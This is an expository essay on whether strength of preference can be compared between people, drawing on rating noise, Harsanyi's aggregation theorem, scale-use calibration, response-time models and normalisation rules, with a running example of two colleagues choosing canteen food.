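Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of near-duplicates in PRISM and report that ratings within a pair differed by 23.7 points on average, but that only 20% of the pairs differed by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the other 80% all differed by almost 15 points, the 20% would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7. Yet 44 of those large differences involved exactly the same prompt and answer, and they averaged 35 points. The researchers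 selected these 44 cases for being at least 15 points apart, so 35 points is not a typical difference between repeated ratings. It is safer to conclude that large differences are common than to rely on the average.

Differences this large make it hard to infer strength of preference from single ratings. If Ana's rating can easily change by 15 points when she sees the same content again, a 15-point gap between her ratings of two answers is weak evidence that she prefers one of them. The ratio of two such gaps would be close to meaningless. Comparisons may be less affected, as Shah and colleagues' results suggest, but neither dataset tests this, because people rated each item separately.

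Some of the variation may still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which is how the Bradley–Terry model would represent her. They contrast this with cases where people have no preference and answer only because they have to. For example, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers put 25 of the 44 repeated cases in this category, largely because the content seemed too trivial for anyone to have a real preference, so the count depends on their judgement.

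This kind of noise does not necessarily average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

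They recommend that developers repeat a small set of items when collecting ratings. For Ana, a few dozen would roughly show how much her ratings vary when nothing has changed. The developer could then check whether the gaps between her ratings of different answers are larger than that variation.

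## Why does a scale for each person not show whose preference is stronger?

Suppose an observer has an accurate interval scale for Ana and another for her colleague Ben. The canteen will bring them one platter to share. Ana likes platter X best, Ben likes Y best, and Z is a good second choice for both.

| Platter | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's utilities tripled | Sum with Ana's utilities tripled |
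|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

With the utilities in the second and third columns, Z has the largest sum. Tripling one person's utilities changes only that person's unit, so the new numbers fit the data equally well. But tripling Ben's utilities to 0, 3 and 1.8 gives Y the largest sum, and tripling Ana's instead gives X the largest sum.

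The same problem arises with any data that stay the same when a person's u becomes a·u + c, if the observer can choose a and c separately for each person. Write a₁ for Ana's factor and a₂ for Ben's. The strength of Ana's preference for X over Y, divided by the strength of Ben's preference for Y over X, is

a₁·(1 − 0) / [a₂·(1 − 0)] = a₁/a₂

When the observer compared two of Ana's own gaps, her factor cancelled because it was in both the numerator and the denominator. When the observer compares one of Ana's gaps with one of Ben's, the factors belong to different people and don't cancel, so the ratio can be any positive number. More observations of Ana and Ben would make the ratios between each person's own gaps more precise, but they would not determine a₁/a₂. Similarly, someone with accurate maps of two countries but no scale bar on either can tell that one road is twice as long as another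 on the same map, but not which country is larger.

In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) call a comparison meaningful if it is true for all equally good sets of utilities or false for all of them. By this standard, we can meaningfully say that Ana's preference for Z over Y is 1.5 times as strong as her preference for X over Z, but not that she prefers X to Y more strongly than Ben prefers Y to X. The second comparison does not meet the standard because it is true if a₁ is larger than a₂ and false otherwise.

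Some decisions do not depend on the units. If the canteen tossed a coin between X and Y, Ana and Ben would each have an expected utility of 0.5, so both would rather have Z, which gives each of them 0.6. To choose among the three platters by adding utilities, the observer needs only a rough idea of how the two units compare. If one unit on Ben's scale is worth r units on Ana's, the sums are 1 for X, r for Y and 0.6 + 0.6r for Z, so Z has the largest sum whenever r is between 2/3 and 1.5. But the two sets of data, taken separately, place no limits on r.

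### Units in ratings, lotteries and response times

Suppose Ana rates X 4 points above Y, Ben rates Y 4 points above X, and both have linear reporting functions. Their preferences are equally strong only if a point stands for the same amount of value to both. Ana might reserve a 10 for the best meal of her life, while Ben gives a 10 to the best dish on the canteen's menu. Her 4 points would then probably cover a larger difference in value than his. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that most people space the numbers fairly evenly, but even spacing on each person's scale doesn't show that a point stands for the same amount of value to different people.

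Comparisons of gaps have the same limitation. Ana and Ben can each divide their own range into 32 equal steps, but neither has compared one of her steps with one of his. Stated amounts of money may not show whose preference is stronger either, even though a dollar buys the same lunch for both. If Ben is much poorer than Ana, his preference for something may have to be stronger than hers before he will give up $4 for it.

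In a standard gamble, the observer sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1 by convention. Ana finds Z as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Y. Ben finds Z as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of Y and a 40% chance of X. Their ranges look equally large only because of the convention. If Ben hardly cares what he eats, his whole range might be a tenth as large as Ana's. He could still answer 60%, because he weighs his own small gain against his own small loss.

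In the Bradley–Terry model, the noise in a person's choices sets the unit of the scale, so the observer does not have to pick one, but the unit can differ from person to person. Suppose that Ana takes X over Y 88% of the time and Ben takes Y over X 73% of the time. The model gives a gap between X and Y of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, each measured in units of that person's own noise. Ben may be less consistent because his preference is weaker, or because his tastes vary more from day to day. If his noise has three times the spread of hers, his preference is 1.5 times as strong as hers.

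Adding response times does not show whose preference is stronger. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling the drift, the noise and the boundary together leaves every choice and response time unchanged. If drift equals the utility difference for both people, one person's utility difference could therefore be twice the other's even when their choices and response times are identical.

| Person | Utility difference | Noise | Boundary | Probability of choosing the favourite | Mean decision time |
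|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 s |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 s |

Ben's preference is twice as strong as Ana's, but an observer who sets σ to 1 for both will report a drift of 1 for each. Even an observer who knew that their noise was equal would still have to assume that the same difference in utility produces the same drift in both.

### What a sum of utilities needs

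People can compare either differences in utility or levels of utility. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The answer depends on how much each friend would gain, so this is a comparison of differences. Asking whether Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's also compares differences, whereas asking which of them is worse off compares levels.

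A sum of utilities needs only comparisons of differences. If the observer adds 10 to all of Ben's utilities, the sums for X, Y and Z become 11, 11 and 11.2, and Z is still ahead by 0.2. In general,

Σ(a·uᵢ + cᵢ) = a·Σuᵢ + Σcᵢ

Each person can have a different c, because the constants add the same total to every option. The factor a has to be the same for everyone.

The maximin rule, which John Rawls made famous, depends on utility levels instead. It picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. With the original utilities it picks Z, where the lowest utility is 0.6. Once Ben's utilities are all 10 points higher, Ana is worse off than he is whatever they eat, so the rule picks her favourite, X.

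D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules are possible under different assumptions about what people's scales have in common. A rule here takes everyone's utilities and produces a single ranking of at least three options. D'Aspremont and Gevers use these conditions:

- Pareto: if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, and someone finds it better, it ranks higher. If everyone is indifferent, the two rank equally.
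- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if people swap utility functions.
- Invariance: the ranking stays the same if the observer replaces the utilities with others that are equally good descriptions.

The last condition changes with the assumption about comparability.

| What people's scales have in common | What follows |
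|---|---|
| Neither unit nor origin | Pareto and independence leave only dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail |
| Origin only | The same |
| Unit only | With anonymity as well, the rule must rank options by the sum of utilities |
| Levels only | With anonymity and two further conditions, the rule must be leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next worst-off person |

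The first row is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. For the case of two people, suppose that Ana prefers X to Y and Ben prefers Y to X. Pareto and independence together imply that the ranking depends only on the utilities, not on which options they belong to. If each person has a separate unit and origin, the observer can change these to turn any disagreement into any other, for example by making Ana's gap a thousand times as large. Such changes must not affect the ranking, so the rule has to settle every disagreement in the same way. The result can't always be a tie. Let (2, 0) mean a utility of 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben. If (2, 0) and (1, 0) both tied with (0, 1), they would have to tie with each other, even though Ana prefers the first and Ben is indifferent. The rule must therefore favor the same person in every disagreement.

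It may seem surprising that a common origin adds nothing. Under this assumption the observer may multiply Ana's and Ben's utilities by different factors, but must add the same constant to both. Suppose that the observer doubles Ben's utilities and adds 1 to both people's, then halves Ben's and subtracts 1 from both. Ana's utilities are back where they started, but each of Ben's has gone from u to

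(2u + 1)/2 − 1 = u − 0.5

The observer has moved his origin relative to hers in two permitted steps, so a rule whose result must stay the same after each step can't use the common origin.

If both people's utilities share a common unit, a short argument shows that options must be ranked by the sum of utilities. Suppose we compare X, with utilities (1, 0), to an imaginary platter with utilities (0.5, 0.5). Each person's zero point can be set freely, so the observer may subtract 0.5 from Ana's utility for both options. The utilities become (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which differ only in who gets what, so under anonymity the options are equally good. Z gives both people 0.6, more than the imaginary platter does, so Z ranks above X. The same steps show that any two options with equal sums must tie. Blackorby and colleagues prove this for any number of people.

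The result does not mean that the canteen ought to add up utilities, because it depends on ruling out comparisons of levels while allowing comparisons of differences. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls this assumption "somewhat arbitrary", and Harsanyi also finds it hard to see why anyone would accept comparisons of differences but reject comparisons of levels. If both kinds of comparison are possible, the canteen could use leximin instead. Maskin also derived the sum when both are possible, but he needed further conditions, including that small changes in utility never cause a sudden change in the ranking. If the canteen does want to add up Ana's and Ben's utilities, it has to know r.

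### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to arrive at a sum of utilities without comparing anyone with anyone else. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- A planner who ranks the lotteries on everyone's behalf also satisfies the axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

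It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ + c

If the planner also prefers one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all be positive.

An example shows where the sum comes from. Let Q be a fourth platter that Ana finds as bad as Y and Ben finds as bad as X, so that it has a utility of 0 for both. Suppose that the planner's own utilities are 0 for Q, 1 for X and 2 for Y. A coin toss between X and Y gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. So does a lottery that yields Z with probability 5/6 and Q otherwise. Since both people are indifferent between the two lotteries, the planner must be too:

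(5/6)·U(Z) + (1/6)·0 = ½·1 + ½·2

This makes U(Z) equal to 1.8, which is 0.6·1 + 0.6·2. The planner therefore gives Ana's utility a weight of 1 and Ben's a weight of 2.

This planner brings them Y, but the theorem doesn't require the planner to value Y at 2 and X at 1. Another planner could value X at 2 and Y at 1, and would choose X. A third could value both at 1, and would choose Z. All three satisfy every assumption of the theorem. It shows that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum, but the planner has to decide how much Ben's utility counts relative to Ana's.

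Asking the planner to use equal weights would not solve the problem, because "equal weights" has no definite meaning until something else fixes the units of utility. If the observer doubles Ben's utilities, the first planner's weights become 1 and 1, and the choice is still Y. An observer can make any positive weights equal by changing the units like this.

Amartya Sen complained that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem depend on which utility functions one starts from. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, responds with a version in which a single rule has to cover every possible combination of utility functions. The weights are then the same for all combinations, and adding a condition of symmetry between people makes them equal. But with fixed weights, tripling Ben's utilities can change the ranking of options. Anyone who uses such a rule is therefore already treating the size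 of Ben's numbers as information about him, which assumes a common unit that the rule itself can't provide.

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is a proposal for an AI system that would act on what people would want if they knew more. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a system that acts on everyone's preferences. The system's designers would first have to pick one utility function for each person from all those that fit the person's preferences. The system would then maximise a weighted sum of these functions, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

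Another of Harsanyi's arguments, the impartial observer theorem, does produce equal weights. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If the observer satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and agrees with Ana when imagining being Ana and with Ben when imagining being Ben, the observer ranks options by the average of people's utilities (Mongin and Pivato 2016, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*).

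The units in that average come from the observer's own preferences, which require the observer to already be able to compare being Ana and eating X with being Ben and eating Y. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can know enough about other people's preferences to do this. They also point out that the equal chances are disputable. If observers can assign their own probabilities to being each person, the weights are generally unequal, and different observers can reach different rankings.

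### Do von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure well-being?

Sen also raised a more basic objection, which John Weymark developed in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Harsanyi added up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and Sen and Weymark saw no reason to think that these are the same as the well-being that classical utilitarians wanted to add up. Their argument, which Weymark's later *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* explains, is that the axioms concern only the order of a person's preferences between lotteries, so any increasing transformation of the utilities represents those preferences just as well.

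The objection would matter even if the observer knew how the units compare. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's well-being is the square of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and that the range from 0 to 1 is equally large for both. Z then gives each a well-being of 0.36, for a total of 0.72, while X and Y each give a total of 1. A planner who adds up utilities with equal weights chooses Z, even though it has the lowest total well-being.

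Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, distinguishes two objections. The first is about the shape of each person's scale, taken alone. The second is that Harsanyi's theorem supports only a weighted sum, even if every scale has the right shape. Greaves answers the first, but accepts the second as "well taken" and sets it aside.

Greaves answers that the first objection is about the meaning of a word. Sen and Weymark assume that "well-being" refers to a definite quantity, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility might fail to match. She suggests that the word was never so definite. Someone who calls one cube twice as big as another could mean that its sides are twice as long, that its faces have twice the area or that it has twice the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. Similarly, people could say which of two lives was better before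 anyone had developed decision theory, but "how much better" could have referred to any of several scales. If so, Harsanyi was giving a vague term a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities. Some physics textbooks do much the same when they define "mass" as rest mass.

Greaves also argues that his choice was sensible, because rankings of lotteries reflect how much each change matters to a person. Counting the distinct levels of happiness between two states might not reflect this, and neither might measuring whatever quantity in the brain determines happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire. Greaves regards this part of her case as tentative, because it depends on an unsettled theory of how words get their meanings.

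This is a good reply if nobody has an independent way to say how much better one outcome is than another. That may be true of well-being in general, but the reply is less convincing for strength of preference, because Ana can compare the gaps between sure dishes. With a long enough menu, her comparisons determine a scale. If that scale differed from the one based on her lottery choices, the disagreement would be about more than the meaning of a word. The experiment with French students suggests that the two scales may agree on average after a correction for probability weighting. This is an empirical reason for using lottery utilities, and the two scales might still differ for Ana.

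Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi in a different way. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already ranks sure options by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. If the options are varied enough, each person's well-being must then be a positive affine transformation of her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about lotteries, which excludes cases like the one in which well-being is the square of utility. It also assumes that well-being is comparable between people. Even so, Fleurbaey and Mongin can show only that any other planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions would use a weighted sum of people's well-being, and the weights need not be equal.

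None of these arguments helps the observer compare the strength of Ana's preferences with Ben's. If Sen and Weymark are right, the observer knows neither the shape of each person's scale of well-being nor how the size of Ana's unit compares with Ben's. If Greaves is right, the observer can treat the lottery scales as having the correct shape, but utilities of 3, 0 and 1.8 still describe Ana just as well as 1, 0 and 0.6 do. Greaves points out that the sum of two people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is not well defined without a standard for comparing them.

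Such comparisons may still be meaningful. Greaves considers it a platitude that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Harsanyi argues that judgements about other people's utilities can be mistaken without being nonsense. He expects mistakes to be common when the other person has a very different background, and he admits that he might never find out whether admirers of esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. He thinks people make these judgements by relying on psychological laws that are the same for everyone and explain why tastes differ. An observer who relies on such laws makes an assumption about what Ana and Ben have in common, and neither person's data can provide that assumption.

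## What further assumptions would allow comparison between people?

To say which of two people has the stronger preference, an observer has to assume that they have something in common. With ratings, the observer could assume that both people use the numbers in the same way. With response times, the observer could assume that their decisions are equally noisy and that they decide equally cautiously. With lotteries, the observer usually just decides how much weight to give each person's whole range of utilities.

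### Ratings: a shared reporting function

If Ana and Ben had the same linear reporting function, a point would stand for the same value to both, and the observer could compare the gaps in their ratings directly. One way to check whether people use numbers alike is to have them rate the same things. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues did this with calibration questions in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). These questions ought to have the same answer for everyone. Some were visual, such as how dark a circle is. Others were vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose well-being the respondents rated. The main sample of 3,358 online workers used sliders from 0 to 100 to answer 18 calibration questions and questions about their own lives.

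Apart from random errors, each person's calibration answers were close to a linear function of everyone else's, so two numbers are enough to describe how someone uses the scale compared with the average respondent. One, the shifter, moves all of a person's ratings up or down. The other, the stretcher, spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose Ana and Ben rate three circles and then the platters X and Y.

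| | Light circle | Medium circle | Dark circle | Stretcher | Gap between X and Y | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average respondent | 20 | 50 | 80 | 1 | | |
| Ana | 10 | 50 | 90 | 1.33 | 40 | 30 |
| Ben | 45 | 60 | 75 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |

Before the correction, Ana's preference looks twice as strong as Ben's. Dividing each gap by the person's stretcher makes Ben's preference stronger. The shifter has no effect because it cancels out when the observer subtracts one rating from another.

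The real data contained differences of this kind. People who gave high answers to the calibration questions tended to rate their own lives highly, and people who spread out their calibration answers tended to spread out their other answers too. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics. When people answered again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher persisted, compared with about half for the shifter. This is encouraging for measuring strength of preference, which requires only the stretcher.

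Correcting for differences in scale use barely changed the estimated relationships between life satisfaction and personal characteristics such as age or income, but it changed several of those for anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues explain that people differ less in how they use the scale near the average rating for life satisfaction than near the average rating for anxiety. The variance of well-being, a measure of inequality, fell by more than half after they removed both random errors and differences in scale use.

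These results are all about groups. With a realistic number of calibration questions, the corrected rating for any one person is noisy and biased. Suppose that Ben's true stretcher is 0.5, but the observer is equally likely to estimate it as 0.4 or 0.6. Ben's gap of 20 is then corrected to either 50 or 33, which gives an average of about 42 instead of the correct 40. This bias is small, but Ben's preference seems 1.7 times as strong as Ana's under one estimate and only 1.1 times as strong under the other. The researchers therefore use calibration to correct averages, variances and correlations, not individual answers.

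It is also unclear whether a correction based on circles applies to feelings. The correction strengthened the relationship between people's ratings of their own height and their height in ordinary units, but height, unlike strength of preference, is visible to everyone. Ben might use a narrow part of the scale for circles and all of it for lunches. Vignettes are closer to the topic, but Ana may sympathise more with the person in the vignette, or imagine details that Ben does not. Benjamin and colleagues describe a trade-off: visual questions avoid these biases but correct only for the general part of scale use.

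Even a perfect set of vignettes would not establish that a point on the scale stands for the same intensity of feeling in two people. Suppose Ana feels everything twice as intensely as Ben does, and also imagines other people's feelings as twice as intense as he does. They could still give identical answers to every calibration question. The observer would conclude that they use the scale in the same way, although each point stands for twice the intensity for Ana.

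### The case that scales are roughly comparable

Plant (2024) is more optimistic in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*. He argues that people who want to be understood will try to use a scale as others do. Since they cannot agree on the details in advance, they will settle on the most obvious interpretation. For happiness, he thinks this means evenly spaced numbers that run from the least to the most happiness people can realistically have. He suggests these limits are much the same everywhere, because people share the same biology and go through similar joys and losses, such as falling in love or bereavement.

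He accepts that this does not work for every scale. Dutch men are taller on average than Albanian men, so a Dutchman and an Albanian may mean different heights by "very tall". Ratings of food could have the same problem if Ana and Ben are used to very different restaurants.

Plant also reviews evidence that differences in scale use are small. In one study, a correction based on vignettes changed the average life satisfaction of European countries by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Denmark fell from first place to third, but no country moved from satisfied to dissatisfied. In another study, the correction lowered women's average from 2.95 to 2.91, which moved it from just above men's average of 2.93 to just below it. When another survey asked people to place words such as "bad", "average" and "fantastic" on a scale from 0 to 10, their answers broadly overlapped.

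Plant is cautious about the vignettes. One described a widower with heart problems, little spare money and a family who visited him regularly. About 30% of Germans thought he was satisfied or very satisfied with his life, and about 20% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have disagreed about how his life was going rather than about what the numbers meant, so a correction that treats all such differences as differences in scale use could introduce errors.

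His conclusion that few findings would change is compatible with the large differences that Benjamin and colleagues found. Scale use varied much more within demographic groups than between them. Individual quirks mostly cancel out in the average for a large group, as Plant points out, so ratings may be good enough to compare two countries, but the quirks remain when the observer compares Ana with Ben.

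### Response times: shared noise and a shared boundary

The observer could instead assume that Ana and Ben have equally noisy evidence, and that equal differences in utility give them equal drifts. Whoever has the larger drift would then have the stronger preference. Estimating each person's drift normally takes many choices from that person. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique and colleagues show that one choice per person is enough to find a group's average drift, if everyone also has the same boundary. Their intended application is the data used to train language models, which often combine choices from many anonymous annotators.

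Choices alone can give the wrong answer here, however many people take part. Suppose that 40% of customers prefer platter X to Y with a drift of 2.5, while the other 60% prefer Y to X with a drift of 1. The average drift is

0.4 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4

in favour of X. With a boundary of 1, however, only 47% of customers choose X. The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to everyone's choices at once, would conclude that the group slightly prefers Y. Using the ratio E[Y]/E[T] from the earlier estimators would not help, because its sign depends only on which platter wins more often.

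The new estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on how long it took. Let z be +1 if a person chooses X and −1 if she chooses Y, and let t be her decision time. Echenique and colleagues find the only smooth weight function w for which

E[z·w(t)] = v

whatever the drift v. Since this holds for every person, the average of z·w(t) over the whole group is an unbiased estimate of the average drift, however preferences vary. For a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

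| Decision time (seconds) | Weight of the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

One person who chooses X after 0.2 seconds therefore counts as much as four people who choose Y after 0.5 seconds. In the example, the minority who prefer X take 0.39 seconds on average to choose and the majority who prefer Y take 0.76, so the minority's choices outweigh the majority's.

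The weights depend on the boundary b, which the observer has to estimate from the same data. Let L(λ) be the average of e^(−λt) over all the choices. When λ is large, only the fastest choices contribute much to this average, and

−ln L(λ) / √(2λ)

approaches b. A more accurate version also calculates L(4λ) and uses

[ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)] / √(2λ)

in which the largest source of error cancels. If people choose between different pairs of options, the observer can relate each z·w(t) to the features of the pair by ordinary linear regression. This gives the average importance that people attach to each feature.

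In simulations, the error of the new estimator kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the Bradley–Terry model levelled off well above zero. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They first estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to money and to delay, then averaged these weights to get a target. They then sampled up to 5,000 of the choices, ignoring who had made each one, and tried to recover the target.

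The measure of success was cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two estimates give money and delay the same relative importance. It reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone. Response times therefore brought the estimate to about 4 degrees from the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone, which was already close.

The test provides little evidence about whether people's units are comparable. The target was an average of Bradley–Terry estimates, each in units that depend on that person's own noise and boundary, so more consistent people had more weight in the average. The researchers had no independent measure of how much anyone cared about money or delay. They also compared only the relative importance of the two features, because the overall size of the estimates can't be compared when the boundary is unknown.

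If people have different boundaries, the method can give badly wrong results. Echenique and colleagues prove in an appendix that their estimate of the boundary then approaches the lowest one in the group, and they warn that such differences are "not harmless". Suppose Ana's boundary is 1 and Ben's is 2, and they belong to a large group where everyone has one of these two values. The estimated boundary will be about 1. If Ben has a drift of 0.5, he usually takes more than a second to decide, so his choices get very little weight. On average they count as a drift of only about 0.06, which makes him look nearly indifferent when he is just cautious.

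When the differences are small, the estimate is still approximately right. The appendix also suggests estimating a separate boundary for each group the observer can identify, such as people who used the same interface. This would not help with differences within a group.

Even if people had equal boundaries, they might not share a common unit, because doubling a person's drift, noise and boundary together leaves the data unchanged. An observer can use response times to calculate an average across people, but the average is meaningful only if their units match, which the observer has to assume.

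### Comparing groups with an unknown chronometric function

An observer who doubts the drift-diffusion model can instead assume just that everyone has the same chronometric function. Equal response times then indicate equal strengths of preference in different people, although the observer does not know what those strengths are.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, apply this idea to surveys that ask whether people are happy or unhappy. They assume that everyone switches from one answer to the other at the same level of happiness, and that people answer faster the further they are from that level. Group A is then happier than group B throughout the distribution if, by every time t, the share that has answered "happy" is at least as large in A as in B and the share that has answered "unhappy" is no larger. Without response times, Bond and Lang's conditions for a survey with two answers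 would require everyone in A to be happy and everyone in B to be unhappy.

In an online survey of about 8,000 people, Liu and Netzer could rank the average answers of all the groups they compared on attitudes to risk, satisfaction with work and satisfaction with social life. They could rank only some of the groups on overall happiness, and often could not rank groups on patience. When the survey offered three answers, they could not rank any groups. The middle answer lies between two thresholds, and someone who is further from one is closer to the other, so her response time does not show where she is between them.

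They also tested whether stronger feelings produce faster answers. For example, they asked people who had called themselves "rather happy" whether they were very happy or moderately happy. Those who chose "very happy" had answered the first question faster on average. The same pattern appeared in all 28 such comparisons, and 25 were statistically significant at the 1% level. This is good evidence that the chronometric function slopes downwards, but it does not show that two groups have the same function. Rich and poor people could both answer faster when they feel strongly, yet take different times at the same strength of feeling.

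To reduce this problem, Liu and Netzer divided each person's response times by the time that person took to report their marital status. They also derived a stricter condition under which group averages can be ranked when each group has its own chronometric function. But their method still assumes that everyone switches from "unhappy" to "happy" at the same level of happiness.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, compare strength of preference directly. For each group, they calculate the lead of X over Y at time t:

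H(t) = share who have chosen X by time t − share who have chosen Y by time t

If both groups have the same chronometric function and one group's lead is at least as large as the other's at every time t, its average preference for X over Y is at least as strong. This is because comparing the groups' leads at every time also compares them at every strength of preference. The proof extends the earlier one for a single person's noisy choices, and the result holds for any distribution of preferences and any decreasing chronometric function.

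They first tried the method on questions with a known answer, such as which of two lines is longer, and it distinguished the groups as expected. They then asked a representative UK sample about inequality, gender discrimination, environmental policy and other subjects. On some questions, the method found a difference between groups that the answers alone did not show. On almost 40% of the questions, it contradicted a significant difference in the answers. This means that the group with more support for X did not have the larger lead throughout. It cannot mean that the method ranked the groups the other way round, because at the end of the survey the lead depends only on how many people chose each answer.

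Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that some people give the answer they think is socially acceptable. For example, a woman who opposes gender quotas might feel she ought to support them. Her hesitation would then lengthen her response time.

They also criticise the statistical tests in Liu and Netzer's study, which assume that the condition for ranking two groups holds and check whether the data contradict it. Failing to find a contradiction is weaker evidence than showing that the condition holds. They instead use tests that require a clear difference between the two groups' leads.

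A difference in speed between the groups can still mislead this method. Suppose young and older customers have the same average strength of preference for X, with the same spread, but older customers take twice as long to respond at any given strength. The young group's lead is then at least as large as the older group's at every time, so the observer concludes that young people like X more. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani compared age groups without adjusting for speed because they wanted to apply the same procedure to every question, but they advise other researchers to adjust. They also accept that any such comparison requires people's utilities to have comparable units. Correcting for general speed cannot provide those units, because it removes differences in response time but does not measure how much a given strength of preference matters to each person.

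### Lotteries: normalisation

Choices between lotteries provide no noise or response time to use as a common unit, so researchers often create a unit by normalisation. The most familiar rule gives everyone the same range by setting each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0, as in a standard gamble. Ranking options by the sum of these utilities is called relative utilitarianism.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's theorem. They measure strength of preference by the chance of getting one's best option. If Ana finds one lottery as good as a 70% chance of her best option, with her worst otherwise, and another as good as a 40% chance, her strength of preference is 0.3. The extra condition is that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength, and everyone else is indifferent, the planner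 must be indifferent too. Suppose that a change gives Ana 0.3 and costs Ben 0.3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner maximises a weighted sum, so

w(Ana)·0.3 − w(Ben)·0.3 = 0

and the two weights must be equal. The same argument works for any two people if their preferences are varied enough.

Karni and Weymark include the assumption that 0.3 means the same for Ana and Ben in their definition of strength of preference. They say this is a moral judgement. The planner treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. Karni and Weymark follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that equal capacity for satisfaction was an ethical principle that science could not demonstrate.

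Someone who accepts that aim could instead give everyone's utilities the same variance, which *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues is the most plausible way to give people an equal say. Whitfill and Slocum did much the same when they divided each annotator's stated amounts by that person's standard deviation. The next table shows that the two rules can give different results. Ana and Ben will share one dessert, and their utilities already have equal ranges. Across the four desserts, the standard deviation is 0.42 for Ana's utilities and 0.5 for Ben's, so equalising the variances means dividing each person's utilities by that figure.

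| Dessert | Ana | Ben | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Ice cream | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| Fruit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yoghurt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben get ice cream if their utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, but cake if they are scaled to have equal variances. Ana likes only one dessert much, so most of her utilities are close together, and equalizing the variances stretches her scale more than Ben's.

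Under both rules, adding or removing a dessert that nobody would pick can also change which dessert wins, even if nobody's feelings about cake or ice cream change. If the canteen takes yoghurt off the menu, the standard deviations become 0.45 and 0.47, and ice cream now wins under the rule of equal variances, by 2.34 to 2.22. For the rule of equal ranges, suppose instead that the canteen adds liquorice. Ana finds it as bad as yoghurt, but for Ben it is as far below yoghurt as yoghurt is below ice cream. Liquorice is now Ben's 0, so cake and yoghurt rise to 0.5 on his scale while ice cream stays at 1, and cake beats ice cream by 1.5 to 1.1.

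*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who looked for a principled rule with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, says that in a certain sense their search failed. It adds that every such rule depends on irrelevant options and is vulnerable to lying, unless it lets one person decide everything or sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less than another. In the first table, for example, if Ana claimed to like ice cream no more than yoghurt, cake and ice cream would tie with equal ranges.

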